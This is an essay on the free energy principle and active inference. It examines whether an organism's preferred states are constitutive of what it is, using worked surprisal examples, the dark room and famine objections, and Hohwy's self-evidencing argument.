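# Self-evidencing and the claim that an organism's preferred states define what it is

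## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of what a system must be doing if it persists as a distinct thing. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it in the 2000s, first as a theory of the brain, and he and others have since applied it to cells, plants, species and machines. Several writers on the principle also use it to argue that an organism's most basic preferences are for the states it must keep occupying to go on existing. In their view, those states are part of what the organism is, and its preference for them does not come from goals someone gave it.

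A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C because somebody set it to 20, and it would still be the same thermostat if they set it to 25. A mammal also regulates its temperature, but if its body gets too cold or too hot it dies, and on this view it thereby stops being a mammal. Nobody chose the range it has to stay within. That range depends on the kind of animal, so a hibernating squirrel can survive body temperatures that would kill a person.

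A preference is *constitutive* when a system has it because being in the preferred states is part of being that system. It is *stipulated* when a designer or modeller has written it into the system or a description of it. The thermostat's preference for 20 °C is stipulated. The argument has to establish whether the mammal's preference for 37 °C is constitutive, and in what sense it is a preference at all.

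### States, models and surprisal

A *state space* is the set of all the conditions a system could be in, with one dimension for each thing that can vary, such as temperature, heart rate, blood sugar or position. An animal would be dead in much of its state space. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) begins from this fact. Someone who checked on a living animal at random moments would almost never find it in those lethal conditions. They would keep finding a rabbit, for example, eating, sheltering, sleeping or mating.

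Biologists use the word *phenotype* for an organism's observable traits. Writers on the free energy principle interpret it statistically, as the bounded set of characteristic states in which the organism is most likely to be. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fish, which is more likely to be in water than anywhere else. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) includes the organism's form, its behaviour and the niche it has adapted to among these states, and says that they characterise it as “the kind of organism that it is”. This is already a substantial step from describing where an animal tends to be to saying what it is.

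Friston writes in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that a *generative model* is “just a probability distribution” over sensations and their hidden causes. The distribution, p(s, c | m), gives the probability that a sensation s occurs together with a cause c under a model m. An animal might grow cold because the wind is blowing or because its fur is wet, and the model assigns a probability to each combination of sensation and cause. Summing over all causes gives p(s | m), the probability of the sensation whatever its cause. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the generative model from the *generative process*, which is how the world actually produces the sensations. The animal need not consult its model as a person consults a map. Constant and colleagues write of a model that the organism “instantiates by existing”, and they count cell chemistry, anatomy and the wiring of the brain among the things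 that embody it.

*Surprisal* is the negative natural logarithm of that last probability, −ln p(s | m), and is measured in nats. The less probable the sensation, the higher the surprisal. The term does not refer to the feeling of surprise. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, a sight with very low probability and therefore very high surprisal.

Now suppose that an animal's temperature falls into four bands with the probabilities below. The numbers are invented.

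| Body temperature | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36 °C | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 36–38 °C | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 38–40 °C | 0.055 | 2.90 |
| Above 40 °C | 0.005 | 5.30 |

Although the table doesn't mention goals, comfort or danger, applying "avoid surprising states" to it gives a rule very like "stay warm, but not too warm". An animal that keeps to these habits has an average surprisal of about 0.41 nats, while one that spent equal time in each of the four bands would average about 2.88 nats under the same model. Bruineberg and colleagues give a human example. One expects to measure a core temperature near 37 °C, while 29 °C or 41 °C would be very surprising and a sign that the person's life is in danger.

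In the table, slight overheating has a lower surprisal than a chill only because this imaginary animal runs hot slightly more often than it runs cold. Surprisal depends on how often a state occurs, not on how dangerous it is, so the argument works only if the more dangerous states are also the rarer ones.

*Model evidence* is the same probability, p(s | m), used by statisticians to compare models. The more probable a model makes the data, the more the data count in its favour. Raising model evidence is therefore the same as lowering surprisal. *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* (Parr, Rikhye and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a person, whose temperature has to stay around 37 °C. A thermoreceptor reading of 37 °C is better evidence of the person's continued existence than a reading of −5 °C, so a person who is to stay alive should seek out readings near 37 °C.

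The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the term *self-evidencing*, borrowed from the philosophy of science, for acting and perceiving so that what one observes counts as evidence for the model that one embodies. In *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), he explains that the "self" refers in the first place to a circle, in which a model explains an observation and the observation then becomes evidence for the model. In an earlier article, *Conscious self-evidencing*, he links the idea to identity, holding that a system's model of the states it expects to occupy "defines what kind of system they are".

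### The bound on surprisal

An animal has no way to look up the surprisal of what it senses. To obtain p(s | m) it would have to add up over every possible cause of the sensation, and *The Problem of Meaning* points out that the space of possibilities may be infinite. *Variational free energy*, written F, gets round this. It starts from a guess q(c) about how probable each cause is, and compares the guess with the model:

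F = Σ q(c) ln [ q(c) / p(s, c | m) ]

This needs only the guess and the model, and neither requires the full sum over causes. Since p(s, c | m) equals p(c | s, m) times p(s | m), the expression splits into two terms:

F = KL( q(c) ‖ p(c | s, m) ) − ln p(s | m)

or, for short, F = KL(q‖p) − ln p(s|m). The last term is the surprisal. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the guess lies from the correct probabilities of the causes given the sensation. It is zero when the guess is right and it can never be negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprisal, and whatever pushes free energy down puts a lower ceiling on surprisal.

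The cold animal illustrates how the two terms behave. Its surprisal in the lowest band is 3.22 nats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wind accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 probability of being there and wet fur for the other 0.01. If the animal guesses that wind and wet fur are equally likely, the divergence is 0.14 and the free energy is 3.36. If it shifts its guess to the correct odds of three to one for wind, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy to 3.22. Perception can't lower free energy any further, and the animal is still cold. It has to get back into the 36–38 °C band to bring its surprisal down to 0.11.

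Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that, in general, an organism can lower surprisal only by acting, either on the world, as when an overheated animal moves into the shade, or on its own body, as when it sweats. Perception matters because the right action usually depends on the hidden cause of what the animal senses. For example, a cold animal that blames the wind when the cause is its wet fur will choose the wrong remedy.

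### Boundaries and steady states

The claim presupposes a system with an inside and an outside. A *Markov blanket* is the set of states through which the two influence each other, and they are statistically independent given the state of the blanket. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, this condition is p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b). Someone who already knows the state of the blanket therefore learns nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. The blanket has *sensory* states, which carry influence inwards, and *active* states, which carry it outwards. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a single-celled organism, in which the surface of the membrane supplies the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active ones.

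Ramstead and colleagues find nested Markov blankets around cells, organs, whole organisms, and organisms together with their niches. They hold that the boundary that matters depends partly on what an investigator wants to explain, so a blanket does not identify one privileged self. Anyone who says that preferences are part of what a system *is* therefore has to specify which of these systems they mean.

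The system must also last. A cup of tea left on a table cools to room temperature and stays there, at equilibrium. A living body is not at equilibrium, because food, heat and oxygen constantly pass through it, yet the proportion of time it spends at each temperature can stay much the same from month to month. This is a *nonequilibrium steady state*, which *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines as a state in which the system is away from thermodynamic equilibrium but the probability density over its states stays constant.

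Friston puts a great deal of weight on the condition that the system is in a steady state. Friston and colleagues start from an equation widely used in physics, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, in which the state x changes partly through a regular flow f and partly through random disturbances ω. If the probability density p(x) does not change over time, the flow divides, apart from a correction term, into two parts. One part circulates among equally probable states, and the other runs from less probable states towards more probable ones, offsetting the scattering that the disturbances cause. A system in a steady state will therefore look as if it were avoiding surprising states. Many theories in biology ask what things must do to exist, but Friston and colleagues ask instead, “if things exist, what must they do?” They derive the answer from the mathematics of the steady state, without referring to goals,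 brains or natural selection.

### How an expectation becomes a preference

According to *active inference*, the account of behaviour that goes with the principle, a system acts to bring about the observations that its model makes probable. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) uses two quantities to describe this. Variational free energy measures how well the model fits present sensations, and expected free energy scores possible courses of action by combining their departure from preferred outcomes with the remaining uncertainty.

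Preferred outcomes are represented as a *prior preference*, a probability distribution that gives the wanted outcomes high probability. Modellers usually store the logarithms of these probabilities in a list or matrix labelled C. For the animal in the table, C would be −3.22, −0.11, −2.90, −5.30, which is the column of surprisals with the signs reversed. Parr and colleagues state the principle behind this, that the most probable observations have the greatest self-evidence and so “constitute the preferred outcomes” for the creature.

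A prior preference is a distribution rather than a single set point, so it can be tight or loose. *Consciousness in active inference* treats the physiological quantities an organism must keep within bounds to survive as high-precision prior preferences. Heart rate and blood pressure can vary widely while an animal flees a predator, but blood acidity and core temperature can vary much less.

Modellers also use C for quite different purposes. Parr and colleagues motivate their approach with the person at 37 °C, but they simulate a mouse doing a laboratory task. The mouse hears a sound that signals whether to attend to sight or hearing, and after a delay it picks left or right. The researchers gave it preferences only about the feedback at the end, where they wrote in an expectation that it would be correct and receive milk. A real mouse's liking for milk may well be connected with staying alive,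 but nothing in the simulated mouse depends on getting any.

Engineers stipulate preferences more openly. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) presents two case studies. In one, the prior preferences favour large movements at the sensors, because the aim is to deform the structure as much as possible. In the other, they favour low vibration. The preferences are opposite because the designers had opposite aims. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares ways of specifying preferences for an agent navigating a simple grid, and likewise describes such agents as “endowed with goals”.

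The simulated agents in *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, are an intermediate case. They can start with no clear preferences and learn them from the outcomes they meet as they explore. When an agent has settled into a pattern, the paper describes it as having learned “the kind of creature it is”. Nobody chose those preferences, but they are not constitutive in the way a mammal's are, because the agent would have kept running no matter which preferences it learned. The paper notes that a designer can also place a high prior preference on whatever observation corresponds to reward.

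The entries in C look the same in all these cases, so telling whether a preference is constitutive requires knowing where it came from and what would happen to the system if the preferred states stopped occurring.

### The argument, and two questions about it

In plain words the argument runs as follows.

1. An organism goes on existing, as the kind of organism it is, only while it stays within a limited set of characteristic states.
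2. Those are the states in which one is most likely to find it, so a model that gives them high probability describes what the organism is.
3. An organism that persists in a changeable world must act so as to keep returning to those states, which is to say that it must keep its surprisal low.
4. The states it keeps returning to are therefore the states it prefers, and it has this preference because of what it is, without anyone having assigned it.

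The argument depends mostly on the fourth sentence, which writers on the principle treat in different ways. Bruineberg and colleagues say that here they are turning from a descriptive statement, that adaptive agents mostly occupy characteristic states, to a normative one about what it takes to be adaptive. Others don't make this distinction. *Active inference goes to school* says that a persisting system must “by definition” preferentially occupy its expected states, and *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis* uses “phenotypic”, “preferred”, “characteristic” and “unsurprising” as names for the same states. Friston and colleagues say that low surprisal can be read as high value, because high-probability states are by definition characteristic of the thing in question. If “likely” and “preferred” are equated by definition, nobody can refute the equation,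 but it is unclear whether an opponent has to care about preferences in this sense. The equation needs support beyond the definitions if it is meant as a discovery about organisms.

Friston writes that the brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences, by which he means a mathematical equivalence that can be interpreted in more than one way. So one may, but need not, describe an animal's steady temperature as a preference.

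Philosophers who know the mathematics well disagree about whether the argument works for organisms, the case it was meant for. In May 2026 the ISPSM, a learned society for the philosophy of the sciences of the mind, scheduled a symposium on two books about whether the free energy principle can help us understand the sort of being we are. Hohwy argues in his book that it can, while Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* that it can't. Nave writes from the enactivist tradition, which ties mind closely to the self-maintaining activity of living bodies.

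The other question is whether the argument applies to things that last without acting to do so. Friston and his co-author Klaas Stephan once compared a bird with a snowflake, an example that *“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior* retells. Each must stay within a range of states. The snowflake melts if the air gets too warm, and the bird has limits too, though much wider ones. But only the bird acts on its surroundings to stay within its limits. A pebble is a harder case than a snowflake because it can stay in its characteristic states for a million years without doing anything to stay there. A power grid stays within tight limits, but largely because engineers keep it there.

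Friston and colleagues intend their mathematics to cover any particle, person or artefact that meets their definition of a thing. Someone who bases the claim about preferences on that mathematics alone will have trouble denying preferences to any inert object that meets the definition. Hohwy restricts his discussion to self-organising, active systems, while noting that the scope of the principle is in dispute. This restriction gives him a reason not to attribute preferences to a pebble. It also requires that the system's own activity keep it going, a condition that is not in the definition of surprisal. Systems can meet this condition to different degrees. A bird that finds its own food meets it more fully than a caged bird fed by its keeper.

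## From stability to expected states: Ashby, Friston and the dark room, 1947 to 2020

The idea that a living thing has to work to stay as it is goes back well before Friston. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger famously explained how an animal stays highly organised for years, even though ordered arrangements normally decay. It keeps its own order by making its surroundings more disordered. It takes in food, which is ordered matter, and gives off heat and waste, so disorder still increases overall. This explains how life is possible under the second law of thermodynamics, but not which states a particular animal will keep to, or why anyone should call them its goals.

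### Ashby's selecting machines

William Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1947 he published a paper on how a machine might organise itself. He thought every organism has *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for it to survive. He considered behaviour adaptive when it keeps them within those limits.

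The following year he presented a machine, the homeostat, that did something similar. It had four electrically linked units, each with a swinging magnet whose position affected the currents that moved the other magnets. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit kept changing the connections at random until the magnets settled. In her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) recalls that Ashby's fellow cybernetician Grey Walter mocked it as a "sleeping machine".

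In 1962 Ashby argued that “every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection”, in reply to the common claim that machines cannot select. A pendulum can take up many positions but ends hanging straight down. A cube comes to rest on a face rather than an edge, and a watch runs until its mainspring has unwound. Ashby conceded that these cases are trivial, but he thought that an animal learning to cope with a new environment differs from them only in scale.

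So a pendulum selects too. Ashby accepted this because, as Nave explains, he wanted to rid the science of behaviour of purposes, and if a pendulum needs none then perhaps an animal doesn't either. Many later writers kept his account of stability but brought purposes back, treating the state a system is most likely to return to as a goal it is trying to reach. Nave argues that this is inconsistent. If returning to a likely state is enough for having a goal, then pendulums have goals. If it isn't, then neither an animal nor the control centre of a power grid has a goal just because it returns to a likely state, however complicated the means of return.

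A pendulum hangs vertically because of what it is, and nobody assigned it that position, so it already meets half the description of a constitutive preference. But a pendulum that someone keeps swinging is still a pendulum, whereas an animal whose blood sugar falls too far soon dies. Ashby's concept of essential variables therefore offers a partial way to attribute constitutive preferences to animals and not to pendulums, which equilibrium does not. On Nave's reading, however, Ashby himself would not have supported this distinction, because he took survival to be nothing more than stability under disturbance.

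Ashby also linked stability to models. In 1970 he and Roger Conant published a theorem that they summed up as every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Roughly, whatever keeps a quantity steady has to respond differently to different disturbances, so its responses must mirror how those disturbances work. Friston later cited the theorem as a precedent for his claim that an organism is a model of its environment.

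### Reward becomes expectation

Most theories of choice separate what is likely from what is good. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, one set of quantities describes what tends to follow from each action and another describes the reward. In papers published between 2006 and 2010, Friston proposed a theory that does not use a separate reward.

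*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) sets out Friston's explanation as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark), who wrote it together. Statisticians already lowered free energy to estimate hidden causes, and several neuroscientists had suggested that the brain perceives in the same way. Friston added that action should lower it too, so anything one would have given an agent as a reward can be built into its expectations instead.

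*Reinforcement learning or active inference?* (2009), by Friston and two co-authors, gave a demonstration using a standard test in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back away to gather speed. According to *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, the agent first experienced the correct sequence without being able to intervene. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, the researchers let it act, and it reproduced the sequence without ever receiving a reward. The researchers had still stipulated the preference, because they chose the destination and trained the agent to expect it. By 2015 Friston and his colleagues were defining preferred outcomes in general as “outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior”.

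Friston put Ashby's idea of stability in statistical terms, replacing the limits on each essential variable with a probability distribution. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) connects this with Schrödinger's problem of how organisms resist disorder. Average surprisal over time is entropy in the information-theoretic sense, so an organism that keeps its surprisal low resists disorder. This connection needs care, because this entropy measures how widely a system's states vary, not how much heat it could exchange. A carcass in a freezer can have low entropy by this measure because its temperature is steadier than any living animal's.

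Friston remarked in 2010 that a system cannot know whether its sensations are surprising. Part of the reason is that calculating surprise would require an impossible sum over causes, which variational free energy avoids. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, give a further reason, which is that an animal doesn't know the conditions of its own survival. They distinguish the *bodily distribution*, which describes those conditions, from the distribution that the animal's internal workings generate. In one of their examples, the body needs 37 °C but the internal mechanism regulates it to 38 °C, and the discrepancy builds up over time. In another, someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C adjusts internally to expect it, and would not survive for long.

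Bruineberg and colleagues say that free energy is an upper bound on surprisal relative to the bodily distribution. The derivation shows only that it is an upper bound on surprisal under the animal's model, and this result carries over to the bodily distribution to the extent that the model matches it. An animal with the wrong model could be dying even though its free energy is very low. So something other than lowering free energy from moment to moment must keep the model right, and Friston's usual answer is natural selection.

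### The dark room

If animals minimise surprisal, they ought to look for the most predictable place they can find. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces this idea to a 1992 footnote by the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction, “like the oriental Nirvana”, a state in which nothing surprises you. Mumford didn't mean it as an objection, but others soon did. *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the 2009 paper as saying that friends and colleagues “invariably respond” to the theory by saying it means they should close their eyes, or go to a dark room and stay there.

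*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes the room as dark, empty and well soundproofed, with a comfortable seat, and nothing ever happens in it. Most people would be bored after a few hours there and find a few weeks unbearable, yet they could predict almost everything they sensed. An agent whose only aim is to reduce surprise therefore seems to have no reason to leave.

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton presents the problem as a dilemma about where the probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies with which an agent receives different sensations, the best policy is to shut sensation out, and the theory predicts absurd behaviour. If they depend on how the agent interprets its situation, a theorist can avoid the absurdity by choosing a suitable interpretation. But a theorist can do that for any behaviour, so the theory seems true by definition.

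Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations, which is low in a dark room whoever is in it. H(s | m) is the average surprisal of those sensations under the agent's model m, and agents minimise this second quantity. Someone who arrives at a football match and finds the ground empty receives monotonous sensations but is still surprised. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.40 to the sensations of feeding, 0.30 to resting in its nest, 0.25 to company, and 0.05 to darkness and silence.

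| How the animal spends its time | H(s), in nats | Average surprisal under its model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| In the proportions it expects | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Always in the dark, silent room | 0 | 3.00 |
| Always feeding | 0 | 0.92 |

The dark room has the least varied sensations and the highest surprisal, as Friston says. But the bottom row is awkward for him, because on these figures the animal would do best never to stop feeding, which is the dark room problem again with food in place of darkness. To avoid this, the model has to cover sequences of sensations as well as single ones, so that a third day of uninterrupted feeding is improbable. Friston requires something like this when he says that the models must “embody itinerant wandering” because they were selected in a changing world.

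In the dialogue, an animal's model includes the shape of its body, the wiring of its brain and even the wavelengths to which its eyes respond. Some animals live in caves, and for them darkness is unsurprising. Bruineberg and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on niche construction, say the same of bats. A human leaves the dark room because humans are not that sort of animal. This reply to the dark room problem already contains the constitutive claim, since it explains the departure by what the creature is, without appealing to a goal of finding light or company. It can't independently support that claim, because anyone who doubts that a creature's typical states are thereby its preferred states will doubt the reply for the same reason.

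Friston accepts that “Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist” is a tautology, and compares it with the statement that the fit survive. But he maintains that the theory has further content, because the bound on surprisal implies that adaptive agents must perceive, that is, infer the causes of what they sense. Klein finds this true but hardly controversial, remarking that Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action requires causal contact with the world.

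Thornton illustrates the point about content with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. Another expects checkerboard textures and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third expects the world to be much as people conceive it, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston answers that selection, or a designer, would eliminate the robots with higher average free energy. Clark objects that this assumes the robots have a job to do and that there is a set period to average over. He asks which of the many animals in a wood is supposed to be optimal. Friston says that one could in principle rank them by average surprisal. That ranking would put the animal with the most monotonous life on top, which brings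 back part of the original worry.

Friston and his supporters have generally considered the dark room objection settled. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls it a misunderstanding of the word "surprise" rather than a real problem. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since raised the objection again in a recent book, and a 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* repeats the 2012 answer to him, that surprise is always relative to a model. This answer to the question about darkness seems right, but it leaves open whether an expectation can function as a desire.

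### Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Klein argues that the proposals for getting agents out of the dark room are either at odds with the evidence or computationally intractable. He allows that the free energy principle itself might escape the objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

On the account that Clark defends, wanting a glass of water is predicting that one is drinking it. The prediction is false, and drinking removes the error. But one could also remove the error by ceasing to predict the drink, which is usually easier than finding water. The theory therefore needs some predictions that evidence can't easily change. Sun and Firestone, drawing on Klein, point out that people do change these predictions. Someone who learns that the water is unsafe, or who is keeping a religious fast, doesn't drink. One could write exceptions into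 the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, and after enough exceptions the prediction just describes what the person did.

Junker and colleagues make explicit the dilemma in Klein's argument. Predictions must resist revision if they are to cause action, but the agent has to revise them to learn that something is no longer worth having. Theories with separate desires avoid this problem. Someone who learns that the tap water is contaminated stops wanting it and keeps the rest of their beliefs about water.

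In a short unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds a worry about speed. Correcting a guess by its errors takes time, and an animal has little time when a lion is approaching. He notes that Conant and Ashby, whose theorem Friston cites, considered regulation by error primitive and inferior. This counts against a theory of how brains work, but it counts less against the claim that an animal's preferences depend on what it is, which could be true whatever mechanism underlies them.

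Sun and Firestone's own objection is more general. They compare Friston's reply to B. F. Skinner's defence of behaviourism. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, and Noam Chomsky asked why people then talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this is either false or so vague that it would fit anything. Sun and Firestone think that "we leave because we predict that we don't linger in dark rooms" has the same fault. Either we make no such prediction, or one can invent a similar one to explain dancing, giving to charity and everything else.

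Baltieri and Buckley (2019) had already questioned the puzzle's premise in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They built a simulated agent using active inference and concluded that the paradox comes mainly from the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model's purpose is to guide action, it may be better for the model to be inaccurate in ways that help the agent act.

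Two replies to Sun and Firestone appeared in the same year. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that useful models are skewed. Animals make *optimistic predictions* and act to make them come true. A prediction's *precision*, the confidence the system places in it, determines whether it gives way to the evidence or drives action. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain or lose it through habit, learning and social life. A hunger striker, for instance, has temporarily given more precision to a political expectation than to signals from the stomach. They also argue that the charge of emptiness applies to ordinary psychology, since "We give to charity because we want to be charitable" is no better as an explanation and doesn't say where the want came from.

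*Curious Inferences*, the reply by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, relies on expected free energy. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over the long term has to learn about its surroundings, so it will leave the dark room to explore even if its errors go up for a while. This follows from the formula without any special bias, and it yields testable predictions about, for example, eye movements. They call the free energy principle itself a framework, not a testable hypothesis. The argument works well for curiosity, but it doesn't cover hunger. An animal that already knows exactly where the food is has nothing to learn from going there, so it will go only if it also has a preference for eating.

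Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond to the appeal to optimism with three points:

- They improve the room. An intravenous drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat holds the right temperature, so that every bodily expectation is satisfied. They doubt that anyone would stay in this "Homeostatic Room".
- They argue that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants. A feast is an optimistic prediction for most people and not for an ascetic, and the difference is in their desires, which the theory had promised to do without.
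- Many predictions don't fulfil themselves. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, and nobody who expects a stock-market crash feels moved to cause one.

The last point seems to me the hardest to answer, though Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that gloomy predictions lack the kind of precision that engages the muscles. If so, precision rather than prediction identifies what the agent is after. Junker and colleagues warn that if an agent can adjust precision as it sees fit, the explanation has tacitly reintroduced motivation. One group on the self-evidencing side also rejects the word "optimism". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) observes that an agent at home in the dark would have to count as optimistic for expecting to sit there, and returns to the answer that it depends on the model.

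The Homeostatic Room shows that meeting the conditions for survival isn't enough to satisfy a person. This is a weaker objection to the constitutive claim than to the theory Sun and Firestone are attacking, which is meant to explain the whole mind. Someone can hold that an organism's most basic preferences are part of what it is and still admit that a preference for hill walking isn't.

### The starving animal

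People's first answer to the dark room problem is usually that hunger, a motive as closely tied to survival as any, would make them get up to eat. Klein replies, in a passage Sun and Firestone quote, that predicting hunger isn't the same as being moved by it. Lying in the dark, he could accurately predict that “I will get more and more hungry, and then die”.

The 2012 answer is that hunger is improbable under the animal's model, however predictable it may be from one hour to the next. But hunger may not stay improbable. Suppose an animal's model initially gives being well fed a probability of 0.95 and being hungry 0.05. Hunger then has a surprisal of 3.00 nats and being fed 0.05, so the animal looks for food to avoid surprise. Then a famine leaves it hungry nine days out of ten for a year. If its model follows its experience, the surprisal of hunger falls to 0.11 nats and that of being fed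 rises to 2.30. An animal that avoided surprise would now turn away from food, but real animals in a famine keep looking for it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues discuss almost this case. They write that the model may include expectations of adequate glucose "throughout a famine". These expectations are built into low-level bodily mechanisms, and experience doesn't revise them. This is plausible as a description of animals, but it gives the word "expect" an unusual meaning. The animal expects to be fed even though it rarely has been and everything it has learned indicates that it won't be today. It would also forage badly if it believed food was plentiful. To search well, it has to register that food is scarce and still pursue it, which looks like having a belief and a desire.

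If the relevant frequencies belong instead to the species, a year of famine hardly alters them. But this doesn't help with species whose members mostly fare badly, such as cod, which lay millions of eggs, only a few of which become adult fish. Natural selection preserves whatever helped some ancestors to leave offspring, which needn't be what most of their generation went through. Klein similarly objects to equating existence with good adaptation, because a change in the environment may leave an animal sterile, and so badly adapted, while it goes on existing as before.

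A defender might also argue that severe hunger can't become typical, because an animal that starves for long enough dies. This is true of fatal starvation, and it may be the best defence of the argument, but chronic hunger can last for most of a life. The defender is also now counting hunger as a state to avoid because it leads towards death, rather than because it is rare. Hunger would still lead towards death even if every living member of the species were hungry today.

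Newer versions of active inference deal with the famine more easily because, as Junker and colleagues point out, they store what the agent has learned about the world separately from its preferred outcomes, which are in a list labelled C. In their example, an agent that prefers to see red discovers that its surroundings are entirely blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Similarly, a starving agent can learn that food is scarce without coming to prefer an empty stomach. Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent effectively has desires, and that the theory can't explain this behaviour with predictions alone. Matthen (2023) reaches a similar view of hunger, arguing from how it feels that it is a pure desire and doesn't derive from anything else.

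The separation doesn't help if C is itself learned from experience, as in agents that come to prefer whatever they meet most often. In simulations that Junker and colleagues discuss, such agents came to prefer obstacles where obstacles were more common than the goal. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village. It happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it is the kind of creature that likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In a famine, the same agent would learn to prefer hunger.

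None of this rules out constitutive preferences. An animal's preference for food could be a desire, separate from everything it predicts, that it has because of the kind of body it has. But then its typical states are not what makes the preference constitutive. A starving animal looks for food because being fed is a *viable* state, one in which it can go on existing, however rarely it is in that state. In good times, an animal's viable states are largely the same as its usual ones, so the argument can switch from one to the other unnoticed. In a famine they differ, and the animal's behaviour follows the viable ones. The second step of the argument identifies what an organism is with the states it is most likely to be in, so it needs either a different distribution or a reason why the viable and usual states should agree. Friston looks for that reason in the mathematics of the steady state,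 and Hohwy in the idea that existing already brings norms with it.

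## Hohwy's argument from existence to norms, 2014 to 2026

Hohwy argues that any system that keeps itself in existence thereby has norms, or standards it can meet or fall short of, even though nobody set them. If he is right, being well fed could be the standard for a starving animal, even if the animal rarely meets it. He developed the argument from a term he took from the philosophy of science.

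### A footprint in the snow

In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence for it. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain*, which first appeared in 2014, illustrates this with an example adapted from Peter Lipton's work on inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whatever would best explain the evidence. You see a footprint in the snow outside your window, and the best explanation is that a burglar was there. If someone asks why you believe this, you point to the footprint.

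The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint supports the belief in the burglar. Hempel and Hohwy both consider this circle harmless, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a burglar comes on 1% of nights and leaves a print 80% of the time, and a print appears for some innocent reason on 2% of other nights. Seeing the print raises the probability of a burglar from 1% to about 29%. The hypothesis gains support by explaining the print, and the calculation uses the print only once.

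The circle becomes vicious if someone suggests that hoaxers made the print to frighten you. You can't reply that a burglar must have made it because there was a burglar, since your belief in the burglar rests on the print. If hoaxers were initially as likely as burglars, and just as likely to leave a print, the print raises the probability of both by the same factor and doesn't help you tell which it was. You need independent evidence, such as a forced lock.

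Hohwy applied this pattern to the brain, on the theory that everything it does serves to reduce the error in its predictions of sensory input. The brain's model generates hypotheses about the causes of that input. When they explain the input well, the input becomes evidence for the model. Friston had already written in 2010 that minimising surprise maximises the evidence for an agent's existence, provided one regards the agent as a model of its world. Hohwy named this idea self-evidencing. In his view, the input is evidence for the agent itself because the agent would not exist without input to explain. His blog post *Prediction error minimization and embodiment* adapts Descartes to make the point: “I think (=minimize prediction error), therefore I am.”

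A brain can never independently check its hypotheses about the world, because all its evidence arrives through the senses. Hohwy accepts that, as a result, nobody can rule out that a scientist is feeding their brain false signals. He thinks that anyone who rejects this scepticism must also reject the theory that the brain works by Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs by the rules of probability.

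A footprint is evidence for something separate from the person looking at it, whereas sensory input is evidence for the existence of the agent that receives it. Action also plays a different role. In Hohwy's extension of the footprint example, you expect a burglar and walk to the window to look for a print, which is ordinary evidence-gathering. An animal that sweats until its temperature returns to 37 °C is more like a householder who goes out and treads a print into the snow. The householder's print would be no evidence of a burglar, but the animal's restored temperature is evidence that it is alive, because a dead animal couldn't have cooled itself. So the circle is harmless for the animal's continued existence, but Hempel's defence doesn't extend to everything else an agent might believe and then make true.

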